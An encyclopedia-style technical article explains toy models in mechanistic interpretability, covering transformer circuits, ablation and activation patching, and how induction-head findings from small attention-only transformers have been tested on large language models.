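# Toy models of neural network circuits and how they are tested on full models

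## Toy models, full models and the ways to test one against the other

A toy model is a neural network or mathematical model that researchers deliberately make small or idealised so they can work out its computation completely. It is meant to help explain a full model, which is a trained network with all the usual parts, such as the language model behind a chatbot. This comparison is part of mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks from their weights and internal activity. Researchers find an algorithm in a network small enough to understand, then check whether the large network uses it too.

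Other sciences also use toy models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* calls them "extremely simplified and strongly distorted renderings of their targets" and gives as examples the Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey and Schelling's model of segregation. Such models usually predict poorly, and scientists value them for other reasons. Toy models of neural networks can be tested much more directly than those in ecology, because a researcher with access to the full model can read every weight and intermediate value, change any of them, and run the network again.

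### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at each position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

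A standard layer has an attention part and an MLP part (for "multi-layer perceptron"). If h is the residual stream before the layer, the layer computes

h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

The residual stream's value at any depth is the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added, so researchers can ask how much a single component contributed to an output.

Attention heads move information from earlier token positions to the current one. Each attention layer has several heads working in parallel. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can look at, takes the dot product of the query with every key, and applies a softmax to turn the results into positive weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to average the value vectors from those positions, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds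 the result to the residual stream at the current position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress that where a head looks, which the query and key matrices determine, is separable from what it copies, which the value and output matrices determine. An induction head, for instance, looks for an earlier copy of the current token and raises the logit of the token that followed it.

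An MLP layer processes each position separately. It maps the residual stream to a larger set of neurons (typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions), applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and projects the result back down to the stream's size.

LayerNorm rescales the residual stream vector before each layer uses it. The amount of rescaling depends on the whole vector, so the effect of any one component depends a little on all the others.

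This is the textbook design. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists common departures from it: Llama 3 shares keys and values among groups of heads and puts gates in its MLP layers, and DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture of experts in place of the plain MLP block. So even the standard transformer is somewhat simpler than many models in use.

### Circuits

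A circuit is a set of connected parts inside a network that together carry out one identifiable computation. The idea in its present form comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the image classifier InceptionV1. It defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of features (properties of the input that the network represents) and the weights that connect them. Researchers who study transformers use the word more loosely. In the survey by Barez and colleagues, the nodes of a circuit can be features, whole attention heads or MLP layers, and the edges are the flow of information between them.

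The essay's clearest example is the curve detector. In one early layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. These neurons receive input from simpler curve detectors in earlier layers through 5×5 grids of weights. If an earlier and a later detector have the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid follow the shape of the curve; if their orientations are opposed, the weights are negative. One can read the algorithm from these weights, in which the later neuron responds to small curves tangent to the larger curve at each point along it.

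In a 2020 essay, Olah and colleagues argued that a claim about a circuit is falsifiable because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what will change if they edit the weights. As a demanding test, they proposed setting all the weights by hand, using only one's understanding of the algorithm, and seeing whether the result detects curves. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits*. Their hand-made neurons responded to synthetic curves approximately as the trained ones do, across a range of radii and orientations. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that this rigour comes with a narrower scope, since a statement about a circuit covers far less than a statement about how the whole model behaves.

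### Ways to simplify

One way to get a toy model is to shrink the architecture. In their 2021 framework, Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers, whereas GPT-3 had 96 layers of alternating attention and MLP blocks. They also ignored biases (constants that a layer adds to its result) and LayerNorm. They considered these two omissions superficial, since one can fold a bias into the weights and, up to a varying scale factor, do the same with LayerNorm. But they called leaving out the MLP layers a very dramatic simplification. They did it partly because attention heads raised problems that had not come up in work on vision models and were easier to treat in isolation, and partly because they had had much less success in understanding MLP layers.

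A different approach idealises the data. Nobody has a list of the true features in a language model, so Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, invented some. Each input is a row of n numbers, each number stands for one feature, and each is zero with probability S and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. A very small network must squeeze the row x into m dimensions, fewer than n, and then rebuild it:

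h = Wx, and then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of the matrix W is the direction in which the network stores feature i. The researchers made the features themselves, so they can see exactly which ones the network keeps, which it drops, and which share space in superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

Researchers can also make a toy model by simplifying a trained network, either by compressing its internal states or by replacing or pruning some of its parts. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a common case, in which an analyst uses singular value decomposition to reduce a model's hidden states to the few directions that account for most of their variation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni and Schaeffer, 2025) reports removing every LayerNorm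 step, with some further training, from all the models of the GPT-2 family, which OpenAI released in 2019. In the largest, GPT-2 XL, this raised the loss, the measure of prediction error, by only 0.03. A toy model made this way resembles the full model because it is derived from it, but it may not compute its answers in the same way. The analyst who compresses the hidden states has to assume that it does.

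The first benefit of this simplification is that a model can be analyzed completely. The simplest example in the 2021 framework is a transformer with no layers, which consists only of the embedding matrix followed by the unembedding matrix. Its output depends only on the current token, so the best it can do is learn how often each token follows each other token. The same product of two matrices occurs in every larger transformer, but as one term among very many.

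Toy models also come with known answers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) uses a toy network with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions because measuring superposition exactly requires the true features, which are not known in a real model. The experimenter can also raise or lower the amount of superposition by changing how sparse the features are. *Tracr* (2023) goes further and compiles human-written programs into the weights of a transformer, so the mechanism is known in advance. An interpretability method that can't find the known program has a problem, but the *Tracr* paper calls this test "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

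Toy models also take much less compute to train. To map how a network treats one extra feature as its importance and sparsity vary, Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for every point of their 2022 diagram and averaged the results. This was easy because each network had only two features and one hidden dimension, but training a large language model that many times would take too much compute.

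A full model may not work the same way as a toy model, and on one task small and large networks plainly differ. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", a language model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small does this and found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes, which pass information along in several steps. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) reports small attention-only networks, trained on this task alone, in which two heads solve it by adding their outputs together. The paper suggests, plausibly, that the larger circuit may be overly complex because GPT-2 has many other tasks to perform. Still, someone who had only the small network would have described the wrong circuit for GPT-2. In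 their 2022 paper, Elhage and colleagues likewise wrote of their own results that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers intervene on parts of a full model to find out which ones matter for a behaviour. The simplest intervention is ablation, which means removing or neutralising a part and measuring what changes. Zero ablation replaces the part's output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for the rest of the network.

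Ablation is a blunt tool. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and ablating some layer spoils the answer. The layer might handle the landmark, but it might equally handle the fact that the sentence is in English or that it concerns a location. Activation patching narrows this down, because it replaces an internal activation with one from another input. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example the researcher

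1. runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activations,
2. runs it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrites the output of one MLP layer with the saved value,
3. records how the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" have moved, and
4. repeats this for every other MLP layer.

Both prompts are in English and concern a location, so a shift towards "Paris" points to a layer that processes the landmark. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead identify the components that represent the prompt's language. The experiment can detect only components that respond differently to the two prompts, so what it finds depends on the choice of the second prompt.

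Barez and colleagues write the effect of a set of components S on an input x as

effect of S = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with S replaced),

where M is some score of the output, often the logit of the correct answer or its lead over a wrong one. Ablation fits the same formula, with zeros or averages as the replacement.

Patching can run in two directions between a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which is an altered version of it. In denoising, the researcher copies activations from the clean run into the corrupted run to find which parts are sufficient to restore the behaviour. In noising, the researcher copies corrupted activations into the clean run to find which parts are necessary to maintain it.

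Heimersheim and Nanda use an invented circuit to show that noising and denoising are not mirror images. In their example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising the embeddings, the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour, so noising reveals the whole circuit. Denoising reveals only the neuron, because restoring the head's output alone leaves "Peace" missing, and the neuron needs both words.

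Denoising works better than noising when parts are redundant. If either of two heads can do a job alone, corrupting one changes nothing, so noising misses both, while denoising finds each. Trained transformers contain such backups. In GPT-2 small, when researchers ablate one of the heads that copy the name in the "John and Mary" task, another head takes over much of its work.

A finer version, path patching, sends the replaced value to only one chosen downstream component, while everything else receives the original. This can show whether one part acts on another directly or through an intermediary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, also recommends two controls, patching states that should be irrelevant and repeating the experiment on families of prompts that were not used to find the circuit.

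### Five tests of a toy account

A toy account should be faithful, meaning that it reaches the same outputs as the full model by the same internal steps. Usage varies, and many papers on circuits call a circuit faithful once interventions have shown it to be both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. Researchers test an account on a full model in five ways.

- The structure is present. Researchers search the weights and activations of the full model for the parts that the toy model led them to expect, such as a head with the same attention pattern.
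- Removing it harms the behaviour. Researchers ablate those parts, or patch corrupted values into them, and check that the full model gets worse at the task in question.
- It suffices for the behaviour. Researchers keep the circuit intact, replace the activations outside it with values from a corrupted run, and check that the behaviour remains.
- A number predicted in advance matches. Researchers derive a quantity from the toy account, for example the size of an effect or the result of editing a weight, and only then measure it in the full model.
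- The account survives adding back what the toy model omitted. Researchers restore the missing MLP layers, LayerNorm or realistic data, preferably one at a time, and check whether the same computation still explains the output.

Adding back what a model leaves out has a long history outside computer science. Physicists who assume a frictionless plane know that the assumption is false, and they can add friction later. Philosophers call such deliberate distortions Galilean idealisations, and they call removing them step by step de-idealisation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that certain idealisations are so central to a model that removing them dismantles it. Biases are easy to restore to an attention-only transformer because they mostly add constants to the logits. MLP layers, however, change the residual stream that later attention heads read,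 so an account worked out without them may not hold once they are restored.

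## Attention-only transformers and the induction head

The induction head, the best-known circuit in language models, comes from a toy model. For "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021), Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained attention-only transformers with zero, one and two layers, and rewrote each as a sum of terms simple enough to study one by one. They found the induction head in the two-layer model.

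### What the toy models leave out

Apart from their depth, the models resemble ordinary language models. Most have 12 attention heads per layer and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. They process up to 2,048 tokens at a time and have a vocabulary of about 50,000.

Attention-only transformers contain no MLP layers, which is a drastic simplification. Once a researcher knows where the heads attend, they can trace a path through the attention layers by multiplying the matrices along it into a single matrix. This doesn't work for a path through an MLP layer, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function.

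Biases matter much less, since the weights on an extra dimension of the residual stream that always equals one can do the same work.

The equations omit LayerNorm, but the trained models still apply it. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's average, divides by a measure of its spread, and then applies learned weights and a learned bias. Every step except the division is a fixed operation that merges into the next matrix. The division scales the whole vector by one number, which changes with the input but is the same for every term passing through that LayerNorm. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that omitting LayerNorm makes it hard to compare terms that pass through different sets of layers.

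These models add information about each token's position only to the queries and keys, not to the residual stream. This rules out some algorithms that other transformers can use.

### From layers to paths

A transformer with no layers is the product W_U W_E, where W_E is the embedding matrix and W_U is the unembedding matrix. It can learn only bigrams, which are pairs of adjacent tokens. In larger models, the same product represents the bigrams that the other parts don't, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

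Now add one attention layer. Let t(i) be the token at position i, written as a vector with a one in that token's place and zeros elsewhere. The embedding is W_E t(i). A head with attention weights A(i, j) adds to position i the sum over j of A(i, j) W_O W_V W_E t(j). The unembedding then multiplies everything by W_U. Multiplying out the brackets gives

logits(i) = W_U W_E t(i) + Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ(i, j) · W_U W_OV W_E t(j),

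where W_OV = W_O W_V and each head h has its own matrices. Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion. It turns a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term per path from an input token to the output. The term W_U W_E is the direct path, which skips the attention layer, and every head contributes one further path.

Each head's term contains two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The OV circuit, W_U W_OV W_E, gives the effect of attending to a given token on each output logit. The QK circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, gives the score for attending from one token to another, and a softmax over these scores produces A (position also affects the scores, but is omitted here). The two circuits are separable because, if the model is run once to record the attention patterns and again with those patterns frozen, the logits in the second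 run are a linear function of the tokens.

Together the tables describe skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B C". The head attends from the current token B back to an earlier token A, and this raises the probability that C comes next. For example, a head might attend from "in" back to "keep" and raise the probability of "mind".

This way of storing patterns explains an odd kind of error. The QK circuit relates A to B and the OV circuit relates A to C, but no part of a single head relates all three. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many such bugs in the weights of their one-layer models. This is a good result for the method, because the mistake would be hard to explain from the model's outputs alone.

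The skip-trigram description is still an approximation. Softmax weights sum to one, so more attention to one token means less for the others. If a head attends very strongly to a token from which it copies nothing, its skip-trigrams have almost no effect, as the researchers acknowledge in a footnote. A list of skip-trigrams taken from the weights leaves out how they compete in a particular text. The tables are also enormous, with about 2.5 billion entries for a single expanded OV circuit. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding the one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is clear but nobody can hold the whole model in mind.

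Most heads in the one-layer model use much of their capacity for copying, which raises the logit of the token they attend to. To detect copying without inspecting billions of entries, the researchers used eigenvalues. If M is the OV circuit and Mv = λv with λ positive, then v describes a combination of tokens that raises its own logits. A copying matrix should therefore have mostly positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix has about as many positive as negative ones. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads copy significantly, which agrees with what the researchers saw in the expanded weights.

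The eigenvalues have the same sum as the diagonal entries, each of which is the effect of a token on its own logit. A positive sum therefore means that tokens raise their own logits on average. But a head whose matrix has only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some tokens it attends to, so Elhage and colleagues treat the statistic as strong evidence but not proof.

### Three kinds of composition

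If "Ralph" appeared earlier in the text, a copying head in a one-layer model can raise the probability of "Ralph" wherever the current token makes a name plausible, but it can't use what followed the current token last time. Heads in a second layer can, because they read a residual stream that already includes the first layer's output.

The output of a first-layer head can reach a second-layer head in three ways:

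- Q-composition changes the query, and so what the later head searches for.
- K-composition changes the key, and so which searches a position will match.
- V-composition changes the value, and so what the later head moves once it attends somewhere.

V-composition appears in the expansion of the logits. With 12 heads in each of two layers, the expansion has one direct path, 24 terms for single heads and 144 terms for pairs. Each pair acts as a "virtual attention head" that moves information twice. For instance, two previous-token heads in sequence move information forward by two positions.

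Q- and K-composition appear in the attention scores. A score in the second layer is x(i)ᵀ W_QK x(j), where each x is an embedding plus the outputs of the first-layer heads. Expanding it gives terms in which an earlier head has altered the query side, the key side or both. These terms let attention depend on a token's context as well as on the token itself. The induction head relies on one of these terms.

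### The induction head, step by step

For example, the text "Mr Dursley met Mrs Durs" splits into the tokens Mr, D, urs, ley, met, Mrs, D, urs. The last token, "urs" at position 8, also appears at position 3, followed by "ley" at position 4. This is the pattern A B … A, with "urs" as A and "ley" as B. The circuit predicts "ley" as follows.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it. It goes by position and ignores which tokens are there. At position 4 it copies "urs" into the residual stream.
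2. The stream at position 4 now holds both "ley" and a record that "urs" came before it. *Birth of a Transformer* describes this record as a remapped copy, because the head's matrices turn the embedding of "urs" into a different vector. The model can therefore tell "the previous token is urs" from "this token is urs".
3. In the second layer, the induction head computes its query at position 8 from the current token, "urs". Its key at position 4 comes from the record of the previous token, which is also "urs". The two match, so the head attends from position 8 to position 4.
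4. The head's value at position 4 comes from the token there, "ley". The OV circuit copies it and raises the logit of "ley".

The key has in effect shifted by one position. In symbols, the relevant part of the score is

score(i, j) = t(i)ᵀ M t(j − 1), with M = W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV′ W_E,

where W_OV′ belongs to the previous-token head. If M has large entries on its diagonal, the score is high exactly when the current token equals the token before position j. When the current token has no earlier copy, the induction head attends to a special token at the start of the text and has almost no effect.

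A single layer cannot do this at any reasonable size, because before any head has acted, the stream at position 4 contains only "ley", and nothing in it matches "urs". *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer one that solves the task. *How Transformers Get Rich* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proves that two layers with one head each and no MLP can approximate a basic induction head, with an error that does not grow with the length of the text. Its construction for matching several tokens at once uses more heads in the first layer.

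K-composition is one of two known ways to form an induction head. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes the other, which uses Q-composition. A first-layer head attends from "urs" at position 8 to its earlier copy at position 3 and copies that earlier position's information to position 8. The second-layer head uses this information in its query to attend to the next token, at position 4. This requires positional information in the residual stream, which the toy models of Elhage and colleagues lack, so the choice of architecture helped determine which algorithm Elhage and colleagues found.

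An even smaller model shows the K-composition circuit almost in isolation. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer attention-only transformer with one head per layer to recall labels from a list of item–label pairs. When they rewrote its weights in terms of tokens and positions, each matrix had one dominant diagonal band. The first layer attends to the previous position, the second matches the current item against what the first layer retrieved, and the output layer returns the label. In a further simplified version, they proved that training from zero weights can change only 19 independent quantities. Three of these grew large, one for each operation. Training those three alone produced the induction head slightly faster than training all 19.

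### Checks inside the toy model

Elhage and colleagues tested their proposed mechanism in several ways on the two-layer model. In the most striking test, they drew tokens uniformly at random from the vocabulary and repeated the resulting sequence three times. A head that relied on which words usually follow one another would fail on this text, but the induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence. The model had never trained on text like this, so the result is good evidence that the heads follow an abstract matching rule.

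Attention on repeated random tokens is now a standard test for induction heads. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) classifies a head as an induction head if its average attention to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence exceeds 0.3 on such sequences. The test measures only where a head attends, so it doesn't show what the head copies or how it finds the right position.

If this account of induction heads is right, they should have a copying OV circuit and a matching QK term through the previous-token head, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads scored near the maximum for eigenvalue positivity on both. This test risks being circular, because the researchers had picked out these heads for their strong K-composition. They reply that strong composition could just as well have come with negative eigenvalues, and that nothing in the selection favoured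 copying OV circuits.

Another test concerns the terms that the account ignores. No single virtual attention head seemed important, but 144 small effects could add up. These terms exist only in the expanded equations, so there is no activation to delete. Elhage and colleagues got around this by running the model repeatedly:

1. They ran it normally and saved every attention pattern.
2. They ran it again with those patterns fixed, saved each head's output, and put zeros in its place. Only the direct path then affected the predictions.
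3. They ran it with each head's output replaced by the one saved in the run before. This added the single-head terms.
4. They repeated the last step, which added the terms for pairs of heads.

The drop in loss from each run to the next measures how much the newly added terms contribute. The pairs of heads contributed little, while the single heads in the second layer mattered most. The saved attention patterns already include the effects of Q- and K-composition, so this result is evidence only that V-composition matters little in this model. The researchers expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models.

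### The composition diagram and its correction

To find which heads work together, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the output matrices of each first-layer head by the input matrices of each second-layer head. They measured the size of the product with the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) and divided it by the norms of the two factors. The original diagram showed K-composition between a single first-layer head and a few second-layer heads, and no other significant composition.

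Chris Olah, one of the researchers, later explained that a bug in their software library had made that diagram wrong. The product of a query, key, output and value matrix is huge but has low rank, so the library reordered the factors to save computation. Reordering preserves the nonzero eigenvalues, which are the same for AB and BA, but it can change the Frobenius norm, and AB can even be zero when BA is not. As a result, the library measured only how far an induction head builds its query from the same subspace into which the earlier head moves information, which was narrower than intended. That quantity is large for an induction circuit and small for most other composition, so the bug made the diagram look cleaner than the model was.

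The corrected diagram still shows strong K-composition with the previous-token head, but it also shows more composition elsewhere. In particular, two of the induction heads draw on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens, so the claim that this model contained only the minimal circuit no longer holds. The bug affected only this diagram, so the random-token test, the eigenvalues and the ablation of higher-order terms are unaffected. The original article had already mentioned that induction heads in some other two-layer models match further back than one token.

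### How much the minimal circuit explains

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) measured the gap in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, using a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, trained on web text. They kept only the paths that the minimal account needs and replaced the activations on every other path into the induction heads with activations from unrelated text. The minimal account scored 28.2% on a scale where 0% means it does no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant and 100% means it reproduces the original model's loss on every token. They then added paths back in stages.

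| Information that reaches the induction heads | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Current token for queries and values, previous-token head for keys | 28.2% |
| Also what the other first-layer heads add about those same tokens | 48.6% |
| Also the last few tokens, so that longer matches count for more | 55.2% |
| Also, for one head's key, the identity of the token it might copy | 73.5% |

Some of these additions challenge the original account more than others. Many first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, which adds a transformed copy of the current token to the residual stream, and the induction heads have learned to use that copy. Longer matches extend the same algorithm, since matching "D urs" is stronger evidence that "ley" comes next than matching "urs" alone. The last row shows a separate function, in which one of the two induction heads also attends to tokens that tend to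 recur in general, whether or not the current token has appeared before. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call this parroting.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes a similar experiment, in which the minimal account scored 35%. The experiment used a two-layer model of the same kind and only those tokens after which induction tends to help. When parts of the account were tested separately, the values scored 90% and the queries scored lowest, at 51%. Several refinements raised the overall score to 91%, but the refined version let four first-layer heads act as they normally do, so it explained less about them. The percentages from the two studies are not directly comparable because the scrubbing experiment compared average losses, in which errors in opposite directions can cancel.

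So even in an attention-only model, the two-head circuit is the core of a larger mechanism. The circuit behaves as the account predicts, but the two heads alone are not enough to produce most of the effect.

### What the toy model predicted about large ones

Elhage and colleagues expected the induction circuit to carry over to full models because MLP layers add to the residual stream without blocking it, so attention heads can still communicate directly. They wrote that large models also form many induction heads, and that the basic building block is again K-composition with a previous-token head. They said the circuit appeared to be "a central driver of in-context learning in language models of all ...", but left the evidence for a later paper.

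They were much more cautious about how far this approach could go. MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. For a residual stream of d dimensions, the four attention matrices have about 4d² weights in total, while an MLP layer with 4d neurons has 8d². Less than the remaining third can be understood without the MLP layers, because many attention heads use their output. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) gives an example in a small transformer with MLP layers. The model forms a kind of induction head that estimates how often each state followed the current one, but the first attention layer's output reaches the second layer's queries and keys mainly through the MLP layer between them. Path expansion can trace this route as far as the inputs to the MLP neurons, which are still sums of terms like those for the logits, but it cannot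 multiply through the neurons themselves. In 2021 the researchers had found few neurons in language models that they could interpret.

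## Induction heads in large language models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, asked whether the circuit found in two-layer attention-only models also matters in large ones. They proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning, in which a model uses material in its prompt to improve its predictions. To test this, they studied 34 transformers at many points in training and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. Some models had one to six layers, with or without MLP layers. Others were full-scale language models, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

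### Defining induction heads by what they do

In the toy models, researchers could recognise an induction head from its weights, but MLP layers make this much harder. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). Both conditions are needed because a few heads in full-scale models with more than 16 layers attend to the right token but lower its logit.

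This definition works for a model of any size, but it covers both the K-composition circuit from the toy models and the Q-composition version, which the researchers saw signs of in GPT-2. So a head in a large model can meet the definition without using the toy circuit.

The researchers also needed a measure of in-context learning. They used

score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token,

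averaged over many texts. A model that makes good use of context predicts the 500th token better, so a more negative score is better. In trained models with more than one layer, the score was about −0.4 nats (a nat is the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). This means that the correct token gets roughly 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average. The two positions are somewhat arbitrary, but other choices gave similar results.

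Many other researchers measure in-context learning by few-shot accuracy. They put several worked examples of a task in the prompt and check whether the model solves a new case. Olsson and colleagues preferred the loss because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, though they acknowledged that it doesn't isolate specific behaviours. Much of the later disagreement about induction heads comes from the choice between these two measures.

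### Six arguments

Models with more than one layer acquire most of their in-context learning ability in a short window early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Before this window, the loss is less than 0.15 nats lower at the later of the two positions than at the earlier one. After it, the difference is about 0.4 nats. Induction heads form in the same window, and the training loss curve has a bump there. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, have neither the sudden improvement in in-context learning nor the bump.

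The models' errors changed as one would expect from induction heads. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got much better at predicting the end of "Dursleys", a word that had occurred before. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because until then "Dursley" had always followed "Mrs". This argument from timing is only correlational, though. Olsson and colleagues point out that models might learn in this window to combine layers in general, which would make other circuits possible too. The researchers also had only about 15 snapshots of each full-scale model.

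Their second argument comes from changing the architecture. In an ordinary transformer, an earlier head has to put information about the previous token into the induction head's key. The researchers built this step into the model by mixing each key with the one before it:

new key at position j = σ(α) · kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) · kⱼ₋₁,

where α is a number that each head learns and σ squeezes it to between 0 and 1. If induction heads drive the sudden improvement, one-layer models should now show it, and deeper models should show it earlier. Both predictions came true, although the researchers tested only one- and two-layer models. This is better evidence than the timing alone, because they derived the predictions from the mechanism. It shows that induction is the minimum a transformer needs for the jump, but larger models may use other mechanisms as well.

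The third argument comes from ablation, which showed that induction heads accounted for almost all of the in-context learning score in small attention-only models. Ablation also reduced the score in small models with MLP layers, but those results are harder to interpret because in-context learning there could depend on interactions between attention and MLP layers. The researchers had no ablations for their full-scale models.

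Fourth, they looked for induction heads that do more than copy. They describe three heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that pass the test on random tokens. One repeats earlier passages word for word. Another helps with translation by attending from a French or German sentence to the English word that should come next. The third works on lines such as "March snake: 0", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. From the colon, it puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. These heads seem to match the current text to similar earlier text and predict what followed it. The three hand-picked examples show that induction heads can do this, but not how much of a large model's in-context learning works this way.

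The fifth argument is that the mechanism should help with in-context learning. An induction head searches the text so far for the closest match, and this search improves as the text grows. If earlier layers supply abstract features instead of plain tokens, the same search could match meanings. The sixth argument is that the measurements look much the same in small and large models, with no visible point at which another mechanism takes over. This is the weakest of the six, because a large model has many more heads, and Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of composition could form at the same time and together matter more than induction.

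### How strong the evidence was in 2022

Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence in a table. They rated the evidence that induction heads contribute *some* in-context learning as "strong, causal" in small attention-only models and in small models with MLP layers, and as medium, correlational and mechanistic in large models. They rated the evidence that induction heads account for the *majority* of in-context learning as strong and causal in small attention-only models, medium and causal in small models with MLP layers, and medium and correlational in large models.

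The hypothesis combines three claims, which later experiments support to very different degrees:

- Large language models contain induction heads.
- These heads cause copying, and with it the fall in loss along a text.
- They explain most few-shot learning.

There is now plenty of evidence that large language models have heads that behave like induction heads, but the two-head circuit behind this behaviour is not well established. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) measured prefix matching in Meta's Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads. About 3% of the heads scored 0.3 or more out of 1, and some reached 0.98. They didn't test copying separately, and they note that only a study of the mechanism could confirm that a head is a true induction head. They also say it is unclear how Llama-3's shared keys and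 values affect the circuit.

### Copying in larger models

*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) tests whether language models recall items in the order they appeared. Ablating induction heads made models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families less likely to continue with the item that came next in the original order. Ablating induction heads only in the upper or lower half of the layers had less effect than ablating the same number across all layers, so the heads responsible are spread through the depth of the network.

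Copying usually depends on more than a few heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports an experiment that measured how much better models predict a block of random tokens the second time it occurs. Ablating the five heads with the strongest induction pattern in each model removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of this improvement, depending on the model. Other heads evidently contribute to copying or can take over when these five are missing.

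MLP layers also matter for copying. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) tested eight small open models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families on a synthetic copying task. He zero-ablated the top induction head in each model and compared the damage with that from 24 randomly chosen heads. Ablating the induction head did significantly more damage in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 models. Ablating the MLP layer beside the induction head instead did comparable or greater damage. In Pythia-70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP layer and by 1.41 without the head.

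This comparison is uneven because an MLP layer is much larger than a single head, and zeroing it disrupts many other computations. The result therefore doesn't show that the MLP layer itself finds or copies the earlier token. But even copying, the task the attention-only account was designed to explain, depends on the MLP layer, which the toy models leave out. Saldaña Ulloa therefore claims only that induction circuits are causally involved, not that attention matters more than the MLP layers.

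### Ablations on few-shot tasks

Crosbie and Shutova tested few-shot learning directly in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304 attention heads. They ranked the heads by prefix matching and applied mean ablation to the top 1% or 3%. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads from the same layers.

Some of the tasks use patterns that the models are unlikely to have memorised. In the repetition task, the correct label is "Foo" for "X H X H" and "Bar" for an irregular sequence such as "Z E W F". In a word-pair task, "grape shark" (a fruit and an animal) is "Foo" and "couch soldier" (a piece of furniture and a profession) is "Bar". The word-pair prompts never reuse a pair from the query, so the model has to match categories. The table gives percentage accuracy with ten examples in the prompt; guessing would give about 50%.

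| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% ablated | Random 1% | Top 3% ablated | Random 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
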